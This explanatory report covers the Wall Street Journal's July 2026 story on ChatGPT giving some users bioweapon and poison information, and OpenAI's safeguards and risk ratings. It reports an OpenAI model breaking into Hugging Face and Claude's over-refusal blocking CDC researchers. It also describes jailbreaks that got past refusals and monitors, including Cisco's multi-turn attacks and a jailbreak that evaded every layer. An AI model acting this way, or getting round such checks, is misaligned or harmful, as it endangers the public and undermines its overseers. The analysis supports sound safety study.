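# How OpenAI and other chatbot makers answered the Wall Street Journal's July 2026 report on bioweapon and poison queries

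## What the Journal reported and what its evidence can show

On 25 July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons and poisons, and that some of them had received detailed answers. ChatGPT, a chatbot made by the American company OpenAI, runs on large language models, which are programs that learn from enormous quantities of text and write replies to what users type. OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for help with weapons, but the Journal described cases in which this training had failed. Competitors such as Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and Google, which makes Gemini, also train their models to refuse such requests.

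The queries came after OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT in the summer of 2025. Pearl's (2026) summary for the technology site Gizmodo, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, quotes the Journal directly and gives the main findings. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the relevant queries concerned poisons. Some of the answers gave instructions at the level of a high-school student. Specialists in biology and terrorism later read the exchanges and judged some of them "deadly accurate". OpenAI banned the users and did not notify the authorities. *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, a short item on the AI news site The Decoder, attributes the remark about high-school students to OpenAI's own employees.

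Korean newspapers carried more of the detail. *챗GPT, 생물학 무기·독극물 제조법 술술…“고교 지식만 있어도 따라 한다”* (이, 2026), in the technology daily ETNews, lists questions about making a pathogen spread through the air, weakening the protection a vaccine gives, and producing toxic substances. *“부모 살해할 거야” 독극물 제조법 묻자 술술… AI의 섬뜩한 친절* (김, 2026), in the newspaper Segye Ilbo, reports that early in 2026 a user asked how to make the poison ricin, said it was for killing their parents, and got a detailed answer.

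### Poisons, pathogens and a few terms

"Biological weapons and poisons" covers two different dangers. A poison harms only the people who take it in, and the poisoner has to get it to each of them, so the typical poisoner can kill a few people. Nerve agents can kill crowds, but only if someone produces and disperses a lot of them. A pathogen is a microbe or virus that causes disease, and it multiplies inside the body. Some pathogens also spread from person to person, so a single release could infect people far from where it happened. Others, such as anthrax, hardly spread between people at all.

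If OpenAI is right that most of the queries concerned poisons, then most of these users were asking about something that could kill a relative or a colleague, not something that could start an epidemic. The line between poisons and biological weapons is a little blurry, though. Ricin comes from a plant and cannot spread from person to person, but international treaties ban it as a weapon. None of the coverage explains whether OpenAI counted toxins like ricin as poisons, biological weapons or both.

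The central term in arguments about AI and biology is *uplift*, the increase in a person's ability to cause harm that comes from using an AI model, compared with using only the internet and books. Measuring it requires knowing what people can do both with and without the model. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* describes an early attempt with GPT-4, one of the company's older models. The researchers recruited 50 biology experts with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university course in biology. Within each group, they randomly assigned people to use either the internet alone or the internet plus GPT-4, then gave everyone the same kind of tasks. The uplift was how much more the people with GPT-4 could do than those without it.

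OpenAI worries in particular about "novice uplift", which Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) explains as letting people without a background in biology do potentially dangerous things. Heidecke, who led safety work at OpenAI, told Axios that the company was worried about "replicating things that experts already are very familiar with", and not yet about wholly new biological threats. On this view, a chatbot can be dangerous just by giving a novice knowledge that experts already have.

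An attacker also needs more than knowledge. OpenAI says in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that physical access to laboratories and sensitive materials remains a barrier, though not an absolute one.

*Safeguards* are measures that limit harmful use of a model. They include the refusals a developer trains into the model, automated monitors that scan conversations, account bans, and checks on who may use the more capable versions. A *jailbreak* is a request worded so that a model answers what it is meant to refuse. *Over-refusal* is when a model declines a legitimate request because it resembles a dangerous one. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* reports that restrictions on Anthropic's Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with pathogen information during a hantavirus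 outbreak. Similar concerns apparently shaped decisions at OpenAI, where executives reportedly told staff that the models should not say "no" too often, for fear of blocking health researchers, according to The Decoder's account of the Journal report.

### Who told the Journal, and what they could know

The Journal described its main sources as "current and former employees at the major AI labs, including OpenAI". Pearl notes that it also drew on bioweapons researchers and policy advisers. Someone at OpenAI who handled the flagged conversations could know firsthand that they took place, what ChatGPT wrote, and what the company did about the accounts. An employee of a different lab or a policy adviser could know these things only by hearing them from someone at OpenAI.

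It is also unclear which sources support which claim. Pearl links the list of sources to the Journal's report as a whole. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026), a trade news article that relies partly on Gizmodo, links the same groups to a vaguer claim, that users are asking more about mass violence in general and that chatbots have offered plausible strategies for large attacks. If most of the sources supported only that claim, few people may have vouched for the specific ChatGPT finding.

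This probably doesn't matter for the basic fact that users sent such queries, because OpenAI's reply to the newspaper supports it. By describing what most of the relevant queries were about, OpenAI accepted that they existed, and it has presumably looked at them. The story also fits OpenAI's internal history, which employees were well placed to know. In 2022, when ChatGPT launched, people at OpenAI were unimpressed by its answers in biology and chemistry, according to 이. By 2024 the company's own tests had shown that prolonged questioning could get increasingly dangerous biological guidance from it, as The Next Web recounts, and in 2025 employees were predicting that a person with limited biology training might soon get meaningful help.

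The quality of the answers is much less certain. The Journal, as Pearl quotes it, attributes its sentence about the expert reviewers to "people familiar with the matter", so the phrase "deadly accurate" reached the newspaper second-hand. The coverage does not identify the experts, give the number of conversations they read, or describe the standard they applied. An answer can also be accurate and still omit what a beginner would most need. The employees who made the high-school comparison were estimating, since nobody reports that they tested the instructions on students, and a student may understand every sentence and still fail in the lab.

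Neither judgement measures uplift. If the same information was available in a library, even an accurate answer might have done little more than save the user a few hours. Pearl leans toward this view, and the subheading on the Gizmodo piece says that reliable books are probably more dangerous than AI models for now. The Decoder leaves open whether chatbots create a new risk by delivering fast, tailored knowledge or just make existing information easier to find, and the Journal's findings are compatible with both.

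Testimony of this kind is also probably selective. Employees who talk to reporters about their company's safety failures are likely to be the ones most troubled by those failures, and they will remember the bad conversations. This is a reason not to treat their examples as typical, though not a reason to disbelieve them.

### Where the accounts differ

Some outlets gave the impression that the whole affair was a test. The Yeshiva World's *AI WARNING*, an unsigned item from 27 July, describes "researchers and users" who tested AI models by trying to get information about toxins and pathogens. Pearl, by contrast, finds that the Journal "strongly implies" real use of ChatGPT by members of the public, but concedes that the newspaper never fully explains how anyone detected the queries.

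The Journal probably reported on both a stress test and the activity of ordinary ChatGPT users, which The Next Web describes separately. In the stress test, researchers at the technology company Cisco tried 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five conversational turns, and their success rates ranged from 8% to 88%. The ordinary users numbered in the hundreds, and OpenAI banned their accounts. Pearl's reading of who these users were is the better one because it rests on quotations from the Journal, and OpenAI would have had little reason to ban its own testers.

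The Cisco percentages therefore can't be used to fill in what is unknown about the users. They measure how often determined professionals succeeded against a range of models, and the 88% in The Next Web's headline is the highest of them. They don't show that ChatGPT answered 88% of the people who asked it about poisons, or 8% of them.

Reports also disagree about how many people got what they asked for. *Έρευνα-σοκ της Wall Street Journal* (2026), from the Greek news site iefimerida.gr, says that hundreds of users asked for the information and received it. CybersecAsia likewise moves directly from hundreds of requests to "detailed, workable answers". But 이 specifies that not every user who asked a dangerous question got the same level of answer, and that the exact number of cases is not public. The Decoder says "some" users got step-by-step guides, and The Yeshiva World, though vague about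 who was asking, adds that the models blocked many requests. The best-supported account is that hundreds of users asked and some received the information.

Retellings also exaggerated the expert review. The Next Web changed "deadly accurate" to "dangerously accurate", in quotation marks, which is harmless enough. InternetUA's *ChatGPT довгий час давав рекомендації щодо створення зброї масового знищення* (2026), a Ukrainian item that credits another website, states that the Journal itself engaged the experts and that OpenAI admitted the problem. But in the passages Pearl quotes, people familiar with the matter describe a review that had already happened, and by Pearl's account, OpenAI's reply defended the company's safeguards. OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures*, an incident database entry further removed from the Journal's report,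 states that the answers "have been verified as accurate". Software generated the entry's text, and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, does not present it as an official view. The original claim, attributed to unnamed people, was only that some experts considered some of the answers accurate.

The accounts also differ on smaller points. 이 reports hundreds of queries, while the English-language coverage reports hundreds of users, and one user can send many queries. Pearl places the queries in "last summer", but The Decoder says they have continued "since last summer". 김 dates the ricin case to early 2026, which supports The Decoder's version.

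### What is missing

The public evidence doesn't show whether ChatGPT's safeguard mostly worked or mostly failed, because it includes neither the number of dangerous answers nor the share of requests that ChatGPT refused. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 400 people made these requests. Everything in the Journal's findings could be true if ChatGPT refused 395 of them and gave five a detailed guide, or if it refused 50 and gave the other 350 a detailed guide.

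The figure of "hundreds" includes only people somebody noticed, since Pearl describes users who "were detected or otherwise known to be asking". The real number could be higher by any amount. The "surge" in queries that CybersecAsia attributes to the 2025 upgrade is hard to interpret for the same reason. A more capable model may have attracted more such questions. But OpenAI also deployed additional safeguards with GPT-5, which it released that August and rated as high-risk in biology. Closer monitoring would detect more cases even if users behaved as before. Without a count from before the upgrade, there is no way to separate the two effects.

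It is also unclear which models wrote the answers. The Decoder's account points to GPT-5, but the summer upgrade could also have been ChatGPT Agent, a tool for automating everyday tasks. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*, reported in July 2025 that OpenAI's safety researchers thought the tool could help novices create biological threats. Even if the answers came from GPT-5, that name covers several models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document that accompanied the release, describes a fast model for most questions, a slower one that reasons at length about harder problems, and a router that picks between them. Users who reach their usage limit get a smaller "mini" version. Two people who typed the same question on the same day might therefore have received answers from different models. By July 2026 OpenAI's latest family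 was GPT-5.6, so a failure from the previous summer may no longer exist, and an outsider would need to know which model produced it to check.

Transcripts would help with most of this. Their absence is the clearest difference between the Journal's story and an April 2026 New York Times investigation, which The Star in Malaysia ran as *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026). For that investigation, scientists gave reporters their own conversations with chatbots. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shared exchanges with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and withheld others as too dangerous. Another scientist, speaking anonymously, described an 8,000-word answer from a Google research tool. Reporters who have the text can show it to a second expert and ask whether the first was right. But Esvelt is an expert who was looking for failures,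 so those transcripts show what the models can produce and very little about what the public asks them for. The Journal's evidence concerns real users, but the transcripts are unavailable, and there are decent reasons to withhold them.

Real queries about poisons don't establish that the users intended harm. A person with an ordinary account can ask about ricin out of morbid curiosity, for a novel, or to see whether the chatbot will refuse, and their logs may look much like a poisoner's. 이 notes that nobody has confirmed whether the users were preparing crimes or testing how the AI would respond, and CybersecAsia reports the same uncertainty about similar attempts on other companies' chatbots. Even the user who spoke of killing their parents might have been doing either. The coverage doesn't mention any attack that resulted from these conversations, but this is less reassuring than it sounds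 because nobody reported the users to the police or followed up on them.

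## What OpenAI said and changed after the report

In a short reply to the Journal, OpenAI said that it designs its models to refuse harmful requests and evaluates them for safety before release, according to Pearl. It also said it can "identify and disrupt attempts to use its models to obtain harmful biological information", though Pearl suspects that the newspaper reworded a spokesperson's statement, so those verbs may not be OpenAI's own. In the reply as Pearl relays it, OpenAI did not deny that ChatGPT gave some users detailed instructions.

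### Refusing, testing and disrupting

OpenAI's statement that it designs its models to refuse doesn't contradict the Journal, which described models answering despite that design. To contradict the report, or at least put its examples in proportion, OpenAI would have to publish how many dangerous requests each model received and what share it refused. The closest available figures are the refusal scores in OpenAI's system cards, which come from test prompts rather than everyday conversations.

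In its statement about evaluation, OpenAI responds to a charge that the Journal doesn't seem to have made. According to The Decoder, OpenAI internally flagged GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer of 2025, and employees kept finding problematic responses after the release. So OpenAI did evaluate the model, and the warning was fairly accurate. If anything, this makes the later answers harder to excuse. Testing what a model knows can't show whether the safeguards OpenAI had added were good enough, which was still an open question.

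The tests also cover poisons less well than pathogens. OpenAI explains in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, that it gives biological tests priority over chemical ones because biological threats could be more severe, and that it uses the biological results to rate both. That priority is sensible for detecting catastrophic risks, but OpenAI told the Journal that most of the queries concerned poisons. If it tested GPT-5 with the same priorities, it tested most thoroughly for the kind of request that users made less often. A system card can confirm that evaluations took place, but to show that they predicted misuse well, OpenAI would need to publish the results alongside what its investigators found in the months after release.

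OpenAI's claim that it identifies and disrupts misuse has the best support, because the Journal reported that the company noticed users asking about poisons and bioweapons and banned them. But "disrupt" can mean stopping an answer before the user reads it or closing the account afterwards. The users who got step-by-step guides received them before OpenAI acted, so a ban could not keep the instructions from them.

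OpenAI doesn't expect to stop every harmful response. In the Astra card, it writes that it worries less about a single response getting past one layer of defence, because it thinks an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help over many steps. It relies on refusals, blocks and bans to create "meaningful friction". By that standard, banning someone after one bad answer could count as a success. This reasoning is fairly convincing for a pathogen but weaker for a poison meant for one person, because the attacker probably needs less help.

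To test the claim, an outsider would need to know when each dangerous answer was sent, when a monitor flagged it, when OpenAI closed the account, and roughly how many users the monitors missed. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological security, similarly asked how quickly and effectively OpenAI's safeguards on ChatGPT Agent would let it detect malicious users and intervene. OpenAI's reply to the Journal, at least as Pearl reports it, contains no figures on this.

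### Later statements

No public point-by-point rebuttal from OpenAI is known. Pearl, The Decoder and CybersecAsia, whose article appeared four days after the Journal's, mention no correction request or remarks by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. InternetUA reports that OpenAI promised to keep improving its protections and tightening its limits on dangerous requests. The promise is plausible, but InternetUA's account is third-hand and unreliable about the rest of OpenAI's reply.

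OpenAI held up its approach to biology as a precedent for handling cyber risks in a post about cybersecurity that was online by 8 August 2026, two weeks after the Journal's report. In the post, OpenAI says that in June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, it set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and work with outside experts. High is a rating in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for rating dangerous capabilities and deciding which safeguards each rating requires.

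OpenAI's July reply also differs from what it said in the spring about the New York Times investigation. The Star reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google said then that the scientists' chats didn't contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Futurism, a technology news site, quotes an OpenAI spokesperson arguing that expert stress testing of this kind does not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm". Pearl's account of the reply to the Journal includes no such argument about uplift.

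OpenAI may have been silent because it didn't know exactly which exchanges the Journal's sources had in mind, whereas the Times had shared its chats with the companies, so they could dispute the contents. The argument about experts also doesn't apply to members of the public, who may know much less biology than the people who tested the models for the Times. Or the spokesperson may have made the argument and the Journal left it out. The silence is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI agreed with the experts who called some answers "deadly accurate".

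### Measures that predate the report

Several of OpenAI's biology measures from 2026 came before the Journal's report, though they could be mistaken for responses to it. The clearest example is its biology bug bounty, which rewards people for breaking its safeguards. On 9 July, 16 days before the Journal published, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was doubling the top payment from $25,000 to $50,000.

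The bounty pays outside researchers to find a *universal jailbreak*, a single prompt that gets a model to answer a set of forbidden questions. The top reward was $25,000 in the contest for ChatGPT Agent and again in OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), which opened for applications on 25 August and required one prompt to work on all ten questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened on 23 April, offered the same sum for five questions and covered the model only in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. In July OpenAI turned the contest into a permanent private programme. Testing of GPT-5.5 ended on 27 July, two days after the Journal's report, but OpenAI had announced that date in advance.

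A bigger reward should attract more skilled people, and a permanent programme is better than one that closes after a few weeks. But the bounty deals with a somewhat different failure from the one the Journal described, because someone who wants to poison a relative needs an answer to only one question, not a prompt that unlocks every question. Participants also sign a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI doesn't say in the announcement how many people have won, so outsiders can't use the contest to judge how strong the safeguards are.

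An article published on 28 July reports that some users had got past ChatGPT's filters by disguising dangerous requests, and that OpenAI has since strengthened the safeguard concerned. The article describes the change as already in place, so OpenAI may well have made it before the Journal published its report. It is still the measure most directly linked to the conversations in the report. It also amounts to a small concession that the safeguard had not worked.

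OpenAI made a more substantial change with GPT-5.6, introducing *activation classifiers* with two versions of the model, Sol and Terra. These are small programs that monitor the numbers inside a model while it writes. If the pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. The German broadcaster DW reported in early July that OpenAI had agreed to delay GPT-5.6's launch at the White House's request because of cybersecurity concerns. By 9 July, OpenAI was inviting bounty hunters to attack the model.

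This kind of tool suits the problem the Journal described because it can act before the user has the answer, which a ban can't do. OpenAI uses it for what the company calls higher-risk use cases, so it may not cover every conversation.

None of these measures with known dates can be a response to the article. They could still be responses to the conversations, which OpenAI knew about before the newspaper did, since it had banned the users. OpenAI doesn't make that connection in the bounty announcement, and public information doesn't show whether the conversations prompted the change or OpenAI would have made it anyway.

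### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 40 days after the Journal's report. The company tested how the model alone, without monitors, handles biology requests. Some of the prompts were synthetic, some came from people trying to break the model, and some came from real use. "Dual-use" requests are ones that could serve either legitimate research or a weapon. OpenAI gives these scores, where 1 is perfect:

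| Type of request | What the score measures | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Safe responses | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.998 |
| Dual-use | Safe responses | 0.926 | 0.911 | 0.970 |
| Benign | Avoiding over-refusal | 0.917 | 0.989 | 0.978 |

If the scores are shares of responses, GPT-5.6 Sol gave an unsafe response to 57 of every 1,000 severe test prompts, and Astra to two. This is a large improvement, but Sol's figure means that the newest model family at the time of the Journal's report failed on a noticeable fraction of the worst requests when it ran without monitors. The failure rate in ordinary use would have been lower, because the monitors should catch some unsafe responses.

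Safety scores fell slightly from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6, while refusals of harmless questions dropped from 83 per 1,000 to 11. This fits the executives' reported wish for fewer refusals, though it doesn't prove that their instruction caused the change. OpenAI may have felt able to loosen the model's own refusals because it introduced the activation classifiers at the same time, which would be reasonable if the classifiers work well.

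With Astra, the balance moved back a little toward caution. Needless refusals in biology rose to 22 per 1,000, double the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI acknowledges as a slight regression. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary published the same day, reports that Astra both handles unsafe requests better and refuses fewer harmless ones, but that claim covers a broader mix of subjects. In biology, the safety gain was probably worth the increase in needless refusals.

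The capability tests also suggest that Astra is stricter than earlier models. OpenAI gave it 60 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge, the lack of which could hold up someone making a biological weapon. Astra scored 63%, below the expert baseline of 80%. When OpenAI counted refusals and partial answers as correct, to avoid underestimating the model's knowledge, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI says Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests.

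On a set of 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, Astra scored 56%, above the expert threshold of 31%. With refusals counted as correct, it exceeded the thresholds on three of OpenAI's four tests. OpenAI treats it as High capability, the rating for a model that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological or chemical harm. OpenAI thinks two of the tests may now be too easy to be informative and says further laboratory studies could change its conclusion, but for now it assumes that the model would be dangerous without its safeguards.

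OpenAI's own tests in 2024 and Cisco's tests had already shown that long conversations were a weakness. For Astra, OpenAI used automated attackers that read each reply and adjust their next message. It scored the model by its worst result, so one harmful answer in 100 attempts would count as failure. This standard is demanding because a model that resists each attempt 99% of the time would survive 100 independent attempts only about 37% of the time. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models against attackers kept out of its training. The company also reruns old jailbreaks on new models, which should show whether a loophole has reopened. But it accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type, and aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

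OpenAI changed the monitors less than it changed the model. A fast classifier still checks whether a conversation touches on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and passes anything suspicious to a slower model that decides whether to block the response. OpenAI updated the fast classifier but says the slower model performs about as well as it did for GPT-5.5. The company tests the system on borderline examples from real traffic, invented ones, and conversations its investigators want to be sure the monitors catch. Those conversations could plausibly include the exchanges the Journal described, but OpenAI doesn't identify any of them.

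In the overview, OpenAI writes that it also trained Astra to apply a stricter refusal boundary to users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. This could give the company a new alternative to a ban, the only response to a worrying user that the Journal reported. A user who asks one ambiguous question about a toxin might keep the account and get more cautious answers from then on. It isn't clear how widely OpenAI uses this in biology. The company states in the system card that it applies a stricter boundary to higher-risk accounts for cybersecurity, but for biology it writes only that the boundary "can be enabled" in high-risk scenarios.

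Almost all of this evidence comes from OpenAI's own testing. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, did the main outside check of Astra on biology. It examined the model's capabilities and its refusals, and it tested two versions with safeguards. OpenAI's summary of this work gives capability scores, including the highest SecureBio had seen on its virology test, but no refusal rates. Refusal rates from an independent tester would be much more informative about the Journal's complaint.

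Astra's stricter refusals on biology are a real improvement and came after the Journal's report, but there is no good evidence that they came because of it. The overview lists seven important things to know about the release, and none of them mentions biology. The documents suggest that OpenAI designed the new safeguards mainly in response to Astra's hacking abilities and a July incident in which an OpenAI model broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI was also discussing Astra publicly by 8 August, so much of the model's training had probably taken place before the Journal published its report.

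### Who gets fuller answers

OpenAI's other response to dangerous questions is *trusted access*, which gives vetted researchers fuller answers on sensitive biology than the public receives. This too began before the Journal's report. *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), an action plan OpenAI published in June, dates GPT-Rosalind, the company's model for biology and drug research, to April 2026, and Rosalind Biodefense, a programme for developers working on pandemic preparedness, to May. The plan describes trusted access as the way to get these tools to government scientists, national laboratories, universities and biosecurity groups. OpenAI monitors how they use the tools and can narrow or withdraw access. It rules out some work altogether, including dangerous experiments that make pathogens more harmful.

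With Astra, OpenAI blocks the public from some dual-use laboratory help, such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus, and offers eligible life-sciences organisations a programme called Trusted Access to Biology Research. Members are still monitored and cannot get the most dangerous kinds of help. This arrangement makes sense as a way out of the dilemma that The Decoder's account of OpenAI's executives suggests. If a virologist can get help through a vetted institution, OpenAI can refuse more often when an anonymous account asks the same question, without cutting off the virologist.

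The programme's value depends on how OpenAI vets researchers. NTI raised this about an earlier version, asking how OpenAI would choose qualified researchers while keeping security tight. In its June plan, OpenAI refers to institutions with the right mission, expertise and governance, which is a reasonable principle but not a procedure outsiders could check. The programme also does little for people who work alone. A doctor with an ordinary account who needs to know about a toxin still depends on the public model to distinguish a medical question from a threatening one.

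## How OpenAI rated GPT-5's biological risk

The Journal's most specific charge, according to The Decoder, is that OpenAI lowered GPT-5's high-risk rating in the fall of 2025, even though employees had kept finding problematic answers after the release. OpenAI's published rating for GPT-5 did not fall, but the public documents can't rule out that the company lowered an internal one.

### The Preparedness Framework

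OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The version that applied to GPT-5, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dates from 15 April 2025. It covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI systems to speed up AI research. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it meaningfully improves novices' ability to create known threats. It reaches Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could make a biological threat from start to finish without a human.

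OpenAI's definition of the High threshold counts anyone with a basic technical background in the field as a novice, so a biology student qualifies but a person with no scientific training may not. OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so it can't lower a rating just because a rival's chatbot now gives the same help. The framework covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The user who asked about ricin and spoke of killing their parents described a far smaller harm. A model could be very good at explaining how to poison one person and still not reach High, though OpenAI says its other safeguards also cover lesser harms.

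Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests and sends the results to its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper testing. For a model rated High, OpenAI must have security controls that make it hard to steal, and safeguards against misuse that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before the public gets access. The group reviews a second report on those safeguards and recommends releasing the model, testing further or strengthening the protections.

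The group only makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, appoints the group's members and chair, and can act without the group's participation. A committee of OpenAI's board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Making one person answerable for a release is reasonable, but it also lets an executive who wants a model to be more useful overrule the safety staff, and the public would probably find out only from a leak.

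Test scores alone don't determine the rating either. OpenAI describes the decision as a holistic judgement, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the framework doesn't discuss the details of the capability tests. An outsider therefore can't work out from the scores what the rating should be.

Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that the April revision also dropped the "low" and "medium" risk ratings, which OpenAI said had played no operational part in its work. By the fall of 2025, a model was High, Critical or neither. OpenAI had no "medium" rating to move GPT-5 down to, so after a formal downgrade the framework would no longer have required the biology safeguards at all.

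### From the June warning to GPT-5

In June 2025, well before it used the rating, OpenAI announced that its upcoming models would bring more biological risk, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk of aiding*. The technology site BGR quotes OpenAI's promise not to release a model that reached High until it was confident that it had sufficiently mitigated the risks.

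ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, was the first release that OpenAI treated as High. OpenAI says in the tool's system card, *ChatGPT agent*, that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and that it chose the rating as a precaution. Press coverage didn't always include that caveat. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) explains the rating by saying the model could potentially give such help, which is true but sounds more like a finding than a precaution.

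OpenAI published the GPT-5 card on 7 August with almost the same sentence and added another reason for the rating. OpenAI considered the model "on the cusp" of the threshold and applied the rating mainly to prepare for later, more capable updates. The Decoder made the stronger claim that OpenAI flagged GPT-5 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. Employees may have put it that way internally, or the caveat may have been dropped again.

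The High rating also did not clearly cover all of GPT-5. OpenAI rates the slower reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, as High and runs the biology monitors on all traffic to that model and its "mini" version. In the card, OpenAI does not say the same about the fast model, gpt-5-main, even though it answers most questions.

### What the tests found

GPT-5 knew a lot of biology, but about as much as a model OpenAI had already released. SecureBio, the nonprofit that later tested GPT-6 Astra, compared gpt-5-thinking with o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model, and with human experts who answered questions chosen to match their specialities:

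| Test | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 41.4% | 42.0% | 22.6% |
| Human pathogens | 53.7% | 58.3% | 30.8% |
| Molecular biology | 48.0% | 49.2% | 32.4% |

OpenAI's own tests had more mixed results. Every model OpenAI tested beat the median expert score of 22.1% on 350 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, but none reached the median expert score of 42% on 108 questions about errors in published laboratory procedures. A third test covered *tacit knowledge*, the practical know-how that scientists learn in the lab and rarely write down. The models outscored four-fifths of the individual experts with doctorates but did not beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. OpenAI also wrote a new test based on 52 procedures that scientists had used themselves and that are not available online. GPT-5 scored highest on it, one percentage point ahead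 of o3.

OpenAI also tested a version of the model trained not to refuse, so that refusals would not hide the information it could provide. That version seemed able to pull together information on all five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release.

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 without treating it as High, and GPT-5 was no better than o3 on most of these tests, so it is hard to argue that GPT-5's rating follows from its scores. People inside the company could have argued that GPT-5 belonged below the threshold, or that o3 belonged above it. OpenAI avoided having to settle the question by treating GPT-5 as High as a precaution. That was probably the right call, given how little anyone knew about what novices could do with such a model.

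### The safeguards the rating triggered

OpenAI trained GPT-5 to refuse all requests for help with biological weapons and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use biology. It then tested the training alone, without monitors. On prompts from testers with relevant doctorates, gpt-5-thinking gave an acceptable response 92.1% of the time, compared with 82.9% for o3. On prompts resembling the riskier part of real traffic, the figures were 95.7% and 89.9%. On both sets, gpt-5-thinking failed roughly half as often as o3. OpenAI chose the testers' prompts to be hard, so the failure rate for ordinary questions would be much lower.

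To catch those failures, OpenAI reused the monitors it had built for ChatGPT Agent and relied on the earlier test results. A fast classifier picked out 96% of the biology conversations. A slower model then separated dangerous content from the rest, and on a set of deliberately hard cases it caught 84% of the dangerous ones. About 35 of every 100 conversations it flagged were harmless. OpenAI says it accepted those false alarms to catch more dangerous content.

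Outside testers got through some of the layers, but rarely all of them. Nineteen people with doctorates in biology spent about 380 hours looking for jailbreaks and reported 46. OpenAI judged that three of these produced information practically useful for a weapon, and that its monitor would have blocked all three. Participants in a contest run by Gray Swan, a security company, made 28,367 attempts. About 1% succeeded against the model, and the monitor would have stopped nearly all of the successes that OpenAI checked. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found one jailbreak that evaded every layer. OpenAI said it was patching that jailbreak, and that anyone developing it in practice would have triggered enough alerts to be banned.

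These are decent results for the danger OpenAI had in mind, someone working for weeks or months toward a pathogen, but they are much less informative about poisons. The first classifier screened for biology, so a question about an ordinary chemical poison may never have reached the second monitor. OpenAI's high-risk dual-use category covered help with self-replicating agents, which excludes ricin, though a toxin could still fall under the weapons category. GPT-5's general training against violent and illegal requests also applied to poisons. If most of the worrying queries concerned poisons, as OpenAI told the Journal, the High rating triggered protections only partly aimed at them. By the time of GPT-6 Astra, the first classifier also screened for chemistry.

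### Safe completion

With GPT-5, OpenAI also changed how it trains its models to handle risky questions. The new method, *safe completion*, trains models to limit the harmful detail in their answers, instead of only choosing between answering and refusing.

Suppose a student asks how manufacturers grow the flu virus to make vaccines. The question is harmless but dual-use, because growing a virus is also a step toward misusing one. Under the older method, the model answered as fully as it could if it classified the request as acceptable, perhaps with laboratory detail that would work for other viruses. If it classified the request as dangerous, it refused, and the student didn't get a fact found in textbooks.

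Under safe completion, OpenAI's policy limits what a reply may contain. It allows general explanations but not instructions somebody could follow in a lab. OpenAI then trains the model to be as helpful as possible within that limit. The student learns that manufacturers grow the virus in hens' eggs or in cultured cells, then inactivate and purify it. If the student goes on to ask for a working procedure, the model should keep to the general account, however good the student's reasons sound. The model should still refuse a request that is plainly about a weapon.

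The method is attractive because the model no longer has to guess who is asking, which is unreliable when a poisoner can claim to be a nurse or a real nurse can phrase a question badly. OpenAI reports that the method made answers safer, especially on dual-use questions, made the remaining failures less severe, and made the model more helpful overall. Testers who compared GPT-5 with o3 on bioweapons questions judged GPT-5 safer 60% of the time. That is a modest improvement, and other differences between the models may account for part of it.

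The method also fails when a model includes a few details too many in an answer that otherwise looks good. This mistake is less obvious than answering a question the model should have refused, and only a specialist may notice it. OpenAI acknowledges in the card that experts disagree about where some of these limits belong and that some higher-risk content might leak as a result, though it thought its policy leaned toward caution. The gap between an explanation and a usable procedure is usually wide for pathogens but much narrower for some poisons, which leaves less room for a partial answer that is both helpful and safe.

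### Whether the rating changed
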